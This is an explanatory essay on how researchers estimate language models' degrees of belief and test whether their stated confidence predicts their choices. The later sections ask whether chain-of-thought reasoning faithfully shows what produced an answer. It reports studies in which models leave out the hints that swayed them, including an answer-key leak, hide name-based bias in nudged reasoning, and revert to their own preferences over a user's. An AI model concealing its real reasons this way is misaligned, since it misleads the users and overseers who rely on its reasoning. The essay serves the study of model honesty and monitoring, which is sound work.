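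In the rain example, subtracting 0.055 from each of the credences 0.71 and 0.40 gives the coherent pair 0.655 and 0.345. If it rains, the sum of squared distances from the truth falls from 0.244 to 0.238. If it stays dry, the sum falls from 0.864 to 0.858. The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases, which is a reason to prefer it when a model's goal is accuracy.

This argument fits poorly with the rule for measuring credence because it applies most clearly to post-trained models, and after reward training the share of "yes" may exaggerate any underlying confidence. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their account to "revealed belief", since the account would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

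### Counting repeated answers

Another way to look for a credence is to ask the model the same question many times and count its answers. If it names Fincher as the director in 95 of 100 separate runs, its credence that he is the director is supposedly about 0.95. If it names Fincher 40 times, Sofia Coppola 35 times and Quentin Tarantino 25 times, its credence in Fincher is supposedly about 0.40.

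When the answer is a single token, repeated sampling is an inefficient way to estimate the output probability, and it depends on the same settings. Temperature changes how often each answer appears, as does top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold p. With p close to 0, almost any model will give the same answer every time, so its consistency is not evidence of its confidence.

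Keeling and Street think that users can avoid these distortions by sampling from the whole distribution at temperature 1, the usual setting in training. But they object that nobody has explained how a model's credence would come to show up in the frequencies of its answers. People's credences generally don't show up this way. A woman who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film, and who has to name someone, will say "Fincher" every time. She would do the same if she were 90% sure, because she is giving the answer she thinks most likely.

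### When an answer has many wordings

An open question, unlike a yes-or-no question, can be answered in many different ways. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water and can choose a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup or a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense, but "bathtub", which is not on the list, is a much more common way to express the right idea and takes up probability that "whirlpool bath" might have had. Because the probabilities of all strings must add up to 1, wordings of the same idea compete with each other, and a wrong option with fewer synonyms can receive a higher probability than the right one.

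Their remedy is to divide each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0002 after the question and 0.00001 after the neutral phrase, it scores 20. If "puddle" has probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005, it scores 2. With the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, this raised accuracy from 33% to 58% on one set of science questions and from 61% to 67% on a set of common-sense questions. On an easier science set, it lowered accuracy from 74% to 63%.

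The score helps to choose between options, but it cannot serve as a credence. Ranking options by this ratio is equivalent to ranking them by how probable the question is given each answer, which ignores how probable each answer was beforehand. Suppose the probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 after the neutral phrase to 0.8 after the question, while that of "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The ratios are 0.89 for "yes" and 2 for "no", so "no" ranks first even though the model still gives "yes" a probability of 0.8.

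Competition between wordings does not always change which answer ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states that it can't when the strings outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If those two have 0.55 and 0.20, and all other strings share 0.25, the first option stays ahead even if the whole 0.25 belongs to synonyms of the second. The credence in the first option is still uncertain, because its own synonyms might account for none or all of the 0.25, so the probability of its meaning could be anything from 0.55 to 0.80.

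Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, estimate the probability of an answer's meaning by adding up the probabilities of its different wordings. They sample about ten answers to a question and have a smaller language model judge, for pairs of answers, whether each implies the other given the question. Answers that imply each other go into one cluster, which gets their combined probability. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the cluster for Paris gets 0.9. When they checked 300 answers by hand, the clustering was right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another.

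From the clusters they calculate the semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of cluster c. It is zero when every answer means the same thing and grows as the meanings spread out. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 over the three strings and 0.33 over the two meanings. On trivia questions, with a base model of 30 billion parameters, a randomly chosen correct answer had lower semantic entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%.

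Clustering by meaning removes much of the competition between synonyms, and the result gives some information about reliability. Kuhn and colleagues do not claim that it yields a calibrated probability for each meaning. That would require adding up every possible way of giving the answer, which they call intractable. They also found that the method worked best at a temperature of 0.5. This makes 0.5 a sensible setting for sorting good answers from bad ones, but not a better guide than any other setting to what the model believes. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) criticizes them for introducing semantic entropy "without proper theoretical grounding", and derives it from standard measures of uncertainty in classification.

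Hedges cause trouble for clustering too. "Probably Paris" does not imply "Paris", so a strict test would put them in separate clusters, and the hedge would take probability away from the answer it supports. The same happens when answers differ in detail. Asked where Anna lives, a model might say "Paris" or "France", which are separate clusters because living in Paris implies living in France but not the reverse. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.6, "France" can have at most 0.4, but a coherent believer who is 0.6 confident that Anna lives in Paris must be at least 0.6 confident that she lives in France.

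### Calibrating against a known answer

Matthew Dixon's *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, from July 2026, builds on this clustering and on a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. Dixon credits such methods with helping to detect false statements by models. In his own method, the researcher lists the possible states of affairs, decides in advance which phrases express each one, and assigns everything else to a category for unmatched language. In his medical example, the model gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 after one prompt, then 0.20 and 0.40 after a reworded prompt. Both phrases express that the case is urgent, so the total probability of an urgent case is 0.60 both times.

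Dixon's next step is to adjust the 0.60 rather than treat it as the probability that the case is urgent. The researcher takes cases for which the right probabilities are known independently, fits a function that converts the model's phrase probabilities into them, and tests the function on new cases. In the medical example, the function might convert 0.60 to 0.51.

Renormalised probabilities can be less accurate when more of what a model might say matches none of the listed states. Let m be the least total probability that the listed states receive, and e the combined error from misclassified phrases and miscalculated probabilities. Dixon proves that, if e is less than m, the absolute errors in the renormalised state probabilities, before calibration, add up to at most 2e/m. With e at 0.03, this limit is 0.075 if the listed states have 0.80 of the probability, and 0.30 if they have only 0.20.

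The main experiment ran two small OpenAI models, one of them GPT-4.1 mini, on simulated cases whose correct probabilities could be calculated exactly from a known statistical model. For each OpenAI model, Dixon fitted the conversion on 240 cases and tested it on 100 others. The recovered distributions were close to the correct ones. Regions designed to contain the correct answer 90% of the time did so in 94% of cases for one model and 90% for the other. The spread of the word probabilities had almost no correlation with the spread of the correct probabilities before conversion, and a correlation of 0.74 after it.

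After paraphrases that kept the information the same, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 94% of trials for one model and 100% for the other. But moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the states cut these figures to 71% and 81%. When Dixon changed a piece of evidence so that it pointed the other way, the estimates moved in the right direction in at least 96% of trials.

In a separate test on 200 short market commentaries, classifying by phrase probabilities gave the right category 88.5% of the time, against 81.5% for percentages that the same model printed. This is further evidence against relying on stated percentages from models without special training, although the gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points.

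These results are encouraging for producing usable probabilities. They are less relevant to belief, and Dixon makes no claim about what a model believes. Calibration removes errors that a credence would include. If a forecaster is 90% confident of rain on days when it rains 70% of the time, good calibration changes her 90% to 70%, even though her degree of belief is 90%. The simulated cases also limited the models to three answers, which took up almost all the probability, so they did not test how well the method works on unrestricted replies.

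### What a satisfactory rule would need

A satisfactory rule must give nearly the same number when only the wording of a question changes. An average over many phrasings depends on who chose them and may describe none of them. For example, if the share of "yes" is 0.71 for one phrasing and 0.35 for another, the average is 0.53. It is more useful to compare, as Dixon does, how far paraphrases and relevant evidence move the number. If paraphrases move it much less, it makes sense to speak of a single credence, but if they move it as much, we can justify at most a range.

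The rule would also need to handle leftover probability without hiding how much there is. Renormalising gives 0.71 in the rain example and 0.80 for the model that usually refuses, so the second figure looks at least as trustworthy as the first. If the leftover probability could all count for the proposition or all count against it, the first credence lies between 0.60 and 0.75, while the second is almost unconstrained, lying anywhere between 0.08 and 0.98.

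The hardest requirement is to give a reason for using the rule other than that it is easy to compute. Hofweber and colleagues say it is natural to expect a more confident model to be more likely to answer "yes", other things being equal. That may well be true, but it only supports ranking propositions by confidence. Squaring the share of "yes" answers would keep the same ranking but turn 0.71 into 0.50. To justify using the share itself, one would have to explain why a model with a confidence of 0.7 should answer "yes" 70% of the time.

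For base models, the training penalty gives a partial explanation, at least on exam-style questions, where it favours probabilities that match how often each answer is right. But Hofweber and colleagues hold that base models generally have no beliefs. The explanation no longer holds for reward-trained models, which might have beliefs.

We would have good reason to treat the share of probability on "yes" as a credence if it predicted the model's decisions across different wordings and stakes. A woman's credence of 0.7 in rain similarly affects whether she takes an umbrella or moves a picnic indoors, as well as what she says when asked.

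## Do a model's answers and choices fit a single underlying belief?

According to interpretationism, having a belief means behaving in the ways that attributing the belief would predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition of this kind by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. Under their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions "sufficiently well" by supposing that it is rational and has them. If this definition is right, researchers can find out whether a language model has beliefs by collecting many of its answers and choices and checking whether one set of beliefs fits them all.

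### Belief as successful prediction

The computer scientist Bryan Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, describes a range of possible agents. At one end, an agent's responses in one situation tell us nothing about its responses in another, so it is useless to talk about its beliefs. At the other end, a perfect reasoner's choices all follow from its starting probabilities and its goals. People fall somewhere in between, and the phrase "sufficiently well" leaves open how close to perfect a system has to be.

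Interpretationism also needs a restriction on desires, because we can explain any behaviour if we are free to choose which desires to attribute. Suppose a model gives rain a 70% chance on both Monday and Tuesday, but accepts a bet on rain for Monday and declines the same bet for Tuesday. We could still say it believes the chance is 70% on both days if we add that it likes to bet on Mondays. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, point out that if an agent's preferences can depend on every detail of a case, some preferences will fit any pattern of choices, whether or not the agent has beliefs. Attributing a belief is therefore informative only if the desires we attribute with it stay fixed from case to case.

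In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for the representations is strong. They are tentative about the dispositions, because it is unclear whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

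Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept that we can predict a model's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, and still deny that it has any. We can predict a thermostat by supposing that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, but few people think a thermostat has beliefs. The interpretationist can answer that we can predict the thermostat just as well, and more simply, from its wiring, whereas nobody can predict a chatbot's answers by hand from its billions of parameters. To the sceptic, this shows only that the idea of belief is convenient for us. Behavioural evidence probably can't settle that dispute, but it can show whether attributing beliefs to models predicts their behaviour. If it doesn't, even interpretationism gives no reason to attribute beliefs to them.

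### Do the stated probabilities agree with each other?

Smolin and Wilder cite work from 2024 by Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths, who asked four leading models of the time for the probabilities of related events. They combined the answers into sums that equal zero for any coherent judge, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

If a model gives rain a probability of 0.4, wind 0.5, both together 0.3 and at least one of them 0.8, adding the first two and subtracting the other two gives −0.2. Consistent probabilities would give zero. The models' results departed from zero in patterns like those found in people.

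Coherence also constrains how credences should change. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.5, and gives dark clouds a probability of 0.9 if rain is coming and 0.3 if it isn't. If the model then learns that there are dark clouds, Bayes' rule requires it to raise its credence in rain to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) measured how far models' revisions depart from this rule. The revisions were nearly Bayesian when models took in evidence in some ways, but in others the models seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb.

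The rule of thumb often gave better results on the final task than exact Bayesian calculation did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately. In the example, dark clouds might actually appear on 60% of dry days rather than 30%, which would make the right credence in rain 0.60. A model that moved only to 0.65 would be inconsistent with its own stated probabilities, but closer to the truth than one that followed them to 0.75.

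*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures coherence in base models from five families by correlating the change in log-odds that Bayes' rule predicts with the change that occurs. The correlation was higher in larger and more capable models. This is a lenient measure, because a model whose revisions were always half the right size would still have a perfect correlation.

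As with people, incoherence of this kind doesn't rule out beliefs, so it matters more whether a model's stated confidence predicts its choices.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, compared seven models' confidence with their actions. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured confidence using token probabilities, stated percentages and, in one experiment, repeated answers.

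The first experiment used bets. As a warm-up, each model had $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at 0.25. A bettor who wants to maximize her expected money should put all $100 on heads. One whose utility is the logarithm of her money should bet a third of it, or (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25). GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every version exactly right, and all the models except Gemma 2 always chose the right side.

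The models did much worse on real forecasting questions from the website Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues first asked for a model's confidence in an event, then gave it the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. If the model was 80% confident and the market's probability was 60%, it should have bet that the event would happen. No model's bets matched its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the wrong side in most cases.

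Learning from the market price, which the models hadn't seen when they gave their confidence, can explain small bets but not bets on the opposite side. A model that sensibly moved from 80% part of the way towards a market price of 60% would bet less, but still on the event.

In the second experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool if they were unsure. Models generally searched more often when they were less confident, but the relationship was only moderate, and for some models it was close to zero. In the third experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should be more willing to change answers it is less sure of. GPT-4o and its smaller version did this best, while the Gemini models did no better than much smaller open models.

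Good calibration did not make a model act consistently. Across the experiments, consistency had an average correlation of only 0.17 with calibration, compared with 0.51 with accuracy. Token probabilities matched the models' actions slightly better than stated percentages did, even though their average calibration error was higher (0.43 versus 0.13). That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because Pal and colleagues used stated percentages only for the bets and searches, but used token probabilities for the user challenges as well.

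Their methods may miss the confidence that a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence to find. They think both explanations are probably part of the answer.

A mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its choices could also come from its preferences. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes models that give useful confidence estimates but keep answering even when wrong answers are heavily penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and declining earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. The tested models would have lost less by following their own stated confidence. But a model might have an accurate credence of 0.6 and answer anyway, because training it to be helpful gave it a strong tendency to answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks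 encourage this tendency.

Other evidence suggests that models don't simply adopt the goals in a prompt. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a second paper by Yamin and colleagues, in which models tended to revert to their own preferences when a user had specified different ones. A choice that looks wrong for the stated stakes may therefore still fit the model's belief if the model is acting on a different preference.

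The gap between confidence and action is not universal. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that reasoning models' stated beliefs agreed well with the options they selected in biochemical optimisation tasks. The same models overreacted to new data, so a belief can guide a model's choices and still be a poor response to the evidence.

### A test that does not assume any preferences

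Yamin and colleagues devised a test that works whatever the model's preferences are. They assume only that the agent's choices are roughly rational. For each action a, let U_a be its expected utility given the agent's belief, and let q_a be the probability that the agent takes it. The agent sets these probabilities to maximise

Σ q_a U_a − C(q)

where C is a cost that rules out perfectly sharp choices. One choice of C gives the softmax rule of quantal response. Another charges the agent for departing from a default policy, as developers do in reward training.

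For any such agent, the belief must be sufficient, meaning that it contains all the information about the outcome that the agent uses to choose. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but recommends treatment for only some of them. If the treated patients turn out to have the disease more often than the untreated ones, the model used information that its 30% estimate left out. No set of preferences can explain this, because preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease.

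The second requirement is that the belief guides action. As the reported probability of disease rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are relatively more valuable when the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions are the only ones that can be tested from reported beliefs, choices and outcomes without assumptions about the agent's preferences.

The study applied both tests to GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Each model received 200 cases in each of four medical tasks, five times each. In one conversation it stated the probability of a condition, and in a separate one it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred.

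All sixteen combinations of model and task failed the test of sufficiency, but by different amounts. When Yamin and colleagues used the model's decision as well as its stated probability to predict a patient's true condition, their prediction error fell by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models, though the true average reduction could be zero for DeepSeek-R1 and the minimal setting of GPT-5. Choices mostly moved in the right direction as the stated probability changed. They clearly shifted with it in nine combinations, might have stayed flat over part of the range in six, and sometimes moved the wrong way in one, Llama on childhood fever.

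The models were much less coherent when tested against the rules of probability. If a patient has a 50% chance of being over 60, and the risk of disease is 30% for people over 60 and 10% for everyone else, the patient's overall risk must be 20%. The models' answers departed from such averages far more than a statistical baseline did, and the models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A stated probability can therefore predict a model's choices fairly well even when it is inconsistent with the model's other probabilities.

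Passing these tests would not prove that a model holds the beliefs it reports. Yamin and colleagues describe passing as closer to "failing to falsify" the report, and note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. A model could also fail despite having a belief. If its underlying confidence is 30% but its statements scatter between 20% and 40%, its decisions will contain information about that confidence that any single statement lacks. One can account for this by treating the belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reveals imperfectly.

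### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder suppose that, for each case, a model has a single degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, which they infer from its answers to many different prompts. If one number for each case predicts the answers, the model behaves as if it had a belief.

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model saw a profile of a patient from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it saw a transcript from Werewolf, a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out who is a werewolf, and judged one player from another's point of view. In the third, it read descriptions of two conditions in a social-science experiment and judged whether the first would produce a higher average result.

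The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI. Each model produced 16 outputs for every case: a numerical probability, two ratings of likelihood on five-point scales, and 13 yes-or-no decisions. When the case was a patient, the model decided whether to screen for the disease and whether to accept a bet that the patient had it. Each output came from a separate prompt, which told the model to write out its reasoning first.

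For each yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder model the probability that the answer is yes (a = 1) as

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(z) means the log-odds of z, log(z/(1 − z)), not the logits in a network's last layer. α and β depend only on the prompt, and z depends only on the case. Since β is positive, a higher belief z always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to answer yes or no when logit(z) equals −α/β. This is the decision threshold, and β determines how sharply the probability of "yes" changes around it.

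For example, a threshold of 0.20 has a logit of −1.39. The probability of "yes" then depends on z and β as follows.

| Belief z | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

Smolin and Wilder assume that a model's numerical answers vary randomly around z, so the stated probability fixes the scale of z. The equations need to be simple, because a single real number could encode any set of answers if the rules for decoding it were complicated enough. When Smolin and Wilder allowed each case two hidden numbers, or let the curves bend more freely, the predictions hardly changed.

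### Predicting answers the researchers held back

Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β for each prompt from one set of cases. For new cases, they inferred z from some of a model's answers and predicted the rest. They did this in both directions, predicting the 13 decisions from the three judgements of likelihood and the judgements from the decisions.

For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and predictability rose roughly in line with general capability.

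Passing this test alone would not convince the sceptic, because a hospital program that raised both its risk score and the strength of its recommendations with a patient's age would pass easily. A harder test is whether the inferred belief predicts what the model does when the stakes change, or when the same stakes are presented in an unfamiliar form.

To run that test, Smolin and Wilder wrote sets of prompts that call for the same decision. One prompt offers a bet that gains r points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the model's probability of disease is z, the expected gain is rz − (1 − z), which is positive when z is greater than 1/(r + 1). With r = 4, the model should accept the bet when z is above 20%. A second prompt describes missing a case as four times as bad as screening a healthy patient, which gives the same threshold. A third tells the model to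 screen if the probability is at least 20%. Smolin and Wilder used values of 2, 4, 9 and 19 for r, giving thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

They then fitted the equation to two of these framings and predicted decisions in the third, writing the threshold τ that the prompt implies directly into the formula:

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Now α and β are the same for every framing, so the formula can be applied to prompts that were not used to fit it. Smolin and Wilder also fitted it to two domains and predicted the third, then tested it on prompts where both the framing and the domain were new. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked decisions almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. For weaker models, they were much less accurate than predictions from a formula fitted to the same domain and framing.

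The weaker models also showed framing effects. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described in another way, much as people who dislike risk do. Suppose such a model has a belief of 0.30 that a patient is ill, and its thresholds are 0.20 for screening and 0.40 for betting. It would usually recommend screening and decline the bet, although the instructions make the two choices equivalent. A single belief with two thresholds explains these seemingly contradictory answers. In the strongest model, the estimated thresholds came close to those in the instructions, and the framing effects largely disappeared.

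Smolin and Wilder conclude that even weaker models may have degrees of belief, though not as probabilities that they combine with a decision rule. This could explain some of the mismatches that Pal and colleagues found, since they took each stated confidence at face value and assumed that the model had adopted the goal in the prompt. But the two studies have no models in common, so we can't tell how much of the difference in their results comes from better models and how much from a test that is easier to pass.

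### How much does one stated probability reveal?

Inferring z from 16 answers is too laborious for everyday use, so Smolin and Wilder tested how well the numerical probability works alone. It recovered over 90% of the above-chance ranking performance of all the other answers combined for the best models, but considerably less for weak ones.

This supports Wagner and Abend's advice to have the model write out the probability, though for a different purpose. They asked whether the stated probability matches the chance of the event, while Smolin and Wilder measured whether it predicts the model's other answers, which a badly calibrated probability can still do.

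A model's stated probability might predict its choices for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Using a two-stage task in which models could abstain, Kumaran (2026) found that reported confidence tracks a model's commitment to its answer more than the answer's correctness. If that holds in Smolin and Wilder's domains, the stated probability is useful partly because it reflects how firmly the model has settled on an answer.

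### Does the belief belong to the weights or to one conversation?

"The model" could mean either the trained network, whose weights (parameters) are the same in every conversation, or an instance, which is the network together with the text of one conversation. We expect instances to share much of what training put into the weights, but to diverge as they receive different evidence or write different reasoning. Philosophers have also proposed that beliefs could belong to something in between, such as the model while it plays a particular persona.

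Smolin and Wilder tested how much instances differ because of their reasoning alone. For each of 30 cases per domain, they sampled five passages of reasoning about the unknown fact from both Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, without asking for a number. They then added a request for the probability to each passage and sampled five answers, which gave 750 answers per model and domain.

About half the variance in the model's probabilities for a given case came from which passage of reasoning it had sampled, even though the evidence about the patient was the same each time. If the model's answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, answers that share the same reasoning would have a standard deviation of about 7 points.

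A second experiment collected all 16 outputs after each passage. Answers given after one passage still helped predict answers given after a different passage on the same case, which suggests that the instances share something. But answers given after the same passage were better predictors, sometimes much better. The experiment did not include the strongest models, whose reasoning might lead to more uniform conclusions.

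Disagreement between instances can also look like incoherence. A researcher who asks one instance for the probability of rain and another for the probability of no rain may get two probabilities that don't add up to 1, even if each instance is coherent by itself. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities from different conversations often broke basic rules such as this one, while stronger models were mostly coherent within a single conversation.

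That coherence is somewhat easy to achieve, because a model that has written 0.75 for rain can use that figure to write 0.25 for no rain. An instance also doesn't necessarily keep the same view. In *From Drift to Coherence*, models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, and their answer probabilities drifted at first. A coherent believer wouldn't expect merely repeating an answer to shift her view in a particular direction.

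It seems best to attribute a standing tendency to the weights and a definite degree of belief to each instance. Suppose half of a model's possible lines of reasoning about a player in Werewolf lead to a belief of 0.9 that he is a werewolf, and the other half lead to 0.3. The average, 0.6, summarises the weights' tendencies and predicts a new conversation as well as any single figure could. But no instance that has finished reasoning holds a belief of 0.6, so a person betting against a particular instance would benefit from knowing which line of reasoning it wrote.

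### Why these beliefs are not token probabilities

Smolin and Wilder's results give interpretationists good reason to attribute beliefs to the most capable models, at least for one-off decisions about a single unknown fact. The results do not show that the raw token probabilities are those beliefs, because Smolin and Wilder inferred z from sampled answers that the models wrote after reasoning, without reading the token probabilities.

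In their equation, the probability that a model recommends screening can differ from its belief in kidney disease because it also depends on the stakes. With a threshold of 0.20 and β equal to 5, a model whose belief is 0.30 recommends screening with probability 0.94. If a missed case became less harmful and the threshold rose to 0.40, that probability would fall to about 0.10, even though the belief stayed the same.

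The token probability when the model answers may be even further from the belief, because the model has already written its reasoning. If that reasoning concludes that screening is worthwhile, the probability of the word "Recommend" will be close to 1, even if the model has put the patient's risk at 30%.

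## Does the chain of thought show the computation that produced the answer?

When a model recommends screening after several paragraphs of reasoning about a patient, those paragraphs explain the recommendation only to the degree that they reflect what actually produced it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to that same degree. Faithfulness involves two separate questions: whether the text includes the factors that influenced the answer, and whether the answer depends on the text.

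Suppose a chemistry question includes a remark that a professor favours option B, and the remark leads two models to choose B. The first writes that it will trust the professor, adds three paragraphs of chemistry and answers B. It has stated the cause of its answer in its chain of thought, but the answer doesn't depend on the chain, because the model would have chosen B without writing anything. The second model never mentions the professor. The remark leads it to write down mostly facts that favour B, and it answers B because of those facts, so its answer depends on a chain that omits the remark's influence.

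### Does the model mention the hint?

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an early experiment on whether models' explanations omit causes of their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biases to prompts, for instance by arranging the solved examples so that the correct answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted toward those the bias favored, and their explanations did not mention the bias.

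Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains by default. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the chain mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a preference for brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

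*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight models, using 300 questions from MMLU and 198 from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems.

1. The model answers a question without any hint.
2. The model answers the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, which the researcher has picked at random.
3. If the answer has changed to the hinted option, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced the model and keeps the case. All other cases drop out.
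4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the chain and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

The disclosure rate is how often the chain of thought acknowledges a hint that changed the answer. If a hint changes 200 answers and 150 of the chains acknowledge it, the rate is 75%.

Five types of hint changed 10,276 answers in Young's study. This count excludes a sixth type, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list and rarely worked. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 read each chain of thought and decide whether the answer relied on the hint. Separately, a program searched the chains for words that pointed to the hint, such as "professor", and a panel of three other models judged the chains that had no such words.

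| What the hint claims about the option | Disclosure rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosure rate, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is right | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata lists it as the answer | 70% | 60% |
| The automated grader expects it | 78% | 81% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79% | 88% |

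With Sonnet as the judge, models disclosed hints most often when the hints involved breaking rules, and least often when using them meant deferring to an expert or to the model's own earlier answer. Young suggests that training may encourage models to flag ethical violations. Disclosure rates ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size accounted for little of this variation. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters, but QwQ disclosed hints 56% of the time and OLMo 81%.

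The choice of judge matters a lot, particularly for the professor hint. The sentence "the professor picked B, but let me check" contains the keyword whether or not the answer relied on the professor. Young writes that the models' ranking is stable across the two methods, but Qwen3.5-27B rises from seventh place under Sonnet to first under the keyword method, with a rate of 99%, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth. DeepSeek-R1's rate under Sonnet was 75%, almost twice what Chen, Benton and colleagues had reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A disclosure rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which hints and which judge were used.

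The result also depends on whether a researcher checks the chain of thought or the final answer. In a rough keyword count, about 87% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only about 29% of the final answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains and in none of its final answers. Young describes this as suppression. A more ordinary explanation is that the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer has no room to describe how the model reached it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

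The third step of the test also has a weakness. A model that gives B and C similar probabilities might switch from C to B after any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one. With one run per condition, a researcher can't tell whether the switch depended on the hint or would have followed any extra sentence.

### Hidden influences can work through the written steps

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's following a hint without mentioning it does not necessarily mean that it made up its written reasoning to justify a decision it had already made.

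Researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 questions from MMLU, asking each one 100 times with a hint about a professor's opinion and 100 times without. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the hinted wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of thought that had reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence into a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

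Since the new prompt contains no hint, any increase in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come from the copied sentences. This rate generally rose as Macar and colleagues copied more of the chain, and it rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The gradual rise is more informative than a high rate at the very end, because the chain usually includes the answer by then. The hint had biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which these models often use when they start to question their reasoning, appeared 30% less often when the hint was present.

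These chains fail the hint test, even though their steps contributed much to the answer. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". Their sample can't show how common it is, since they used one fairly small model and chose questions on which the hint worked.

A second experiment examined biases that nobody had planted. Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview. Only the name on the résumé changed, to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. Models' reasoning almost never includes any mention of gender or ethnicity. But the name affected how often certain remarks appeared, and some remarks, such as that the candidate was overqualified, made a rejection more likely. In a comparison of stereotypically Black female and White male names, differences in what the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision, averaged over eight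 résumés. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the copied chains, because the calculation relies on correlations between remarks and decisions, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

### Cutting, corrupting and resampling a chain

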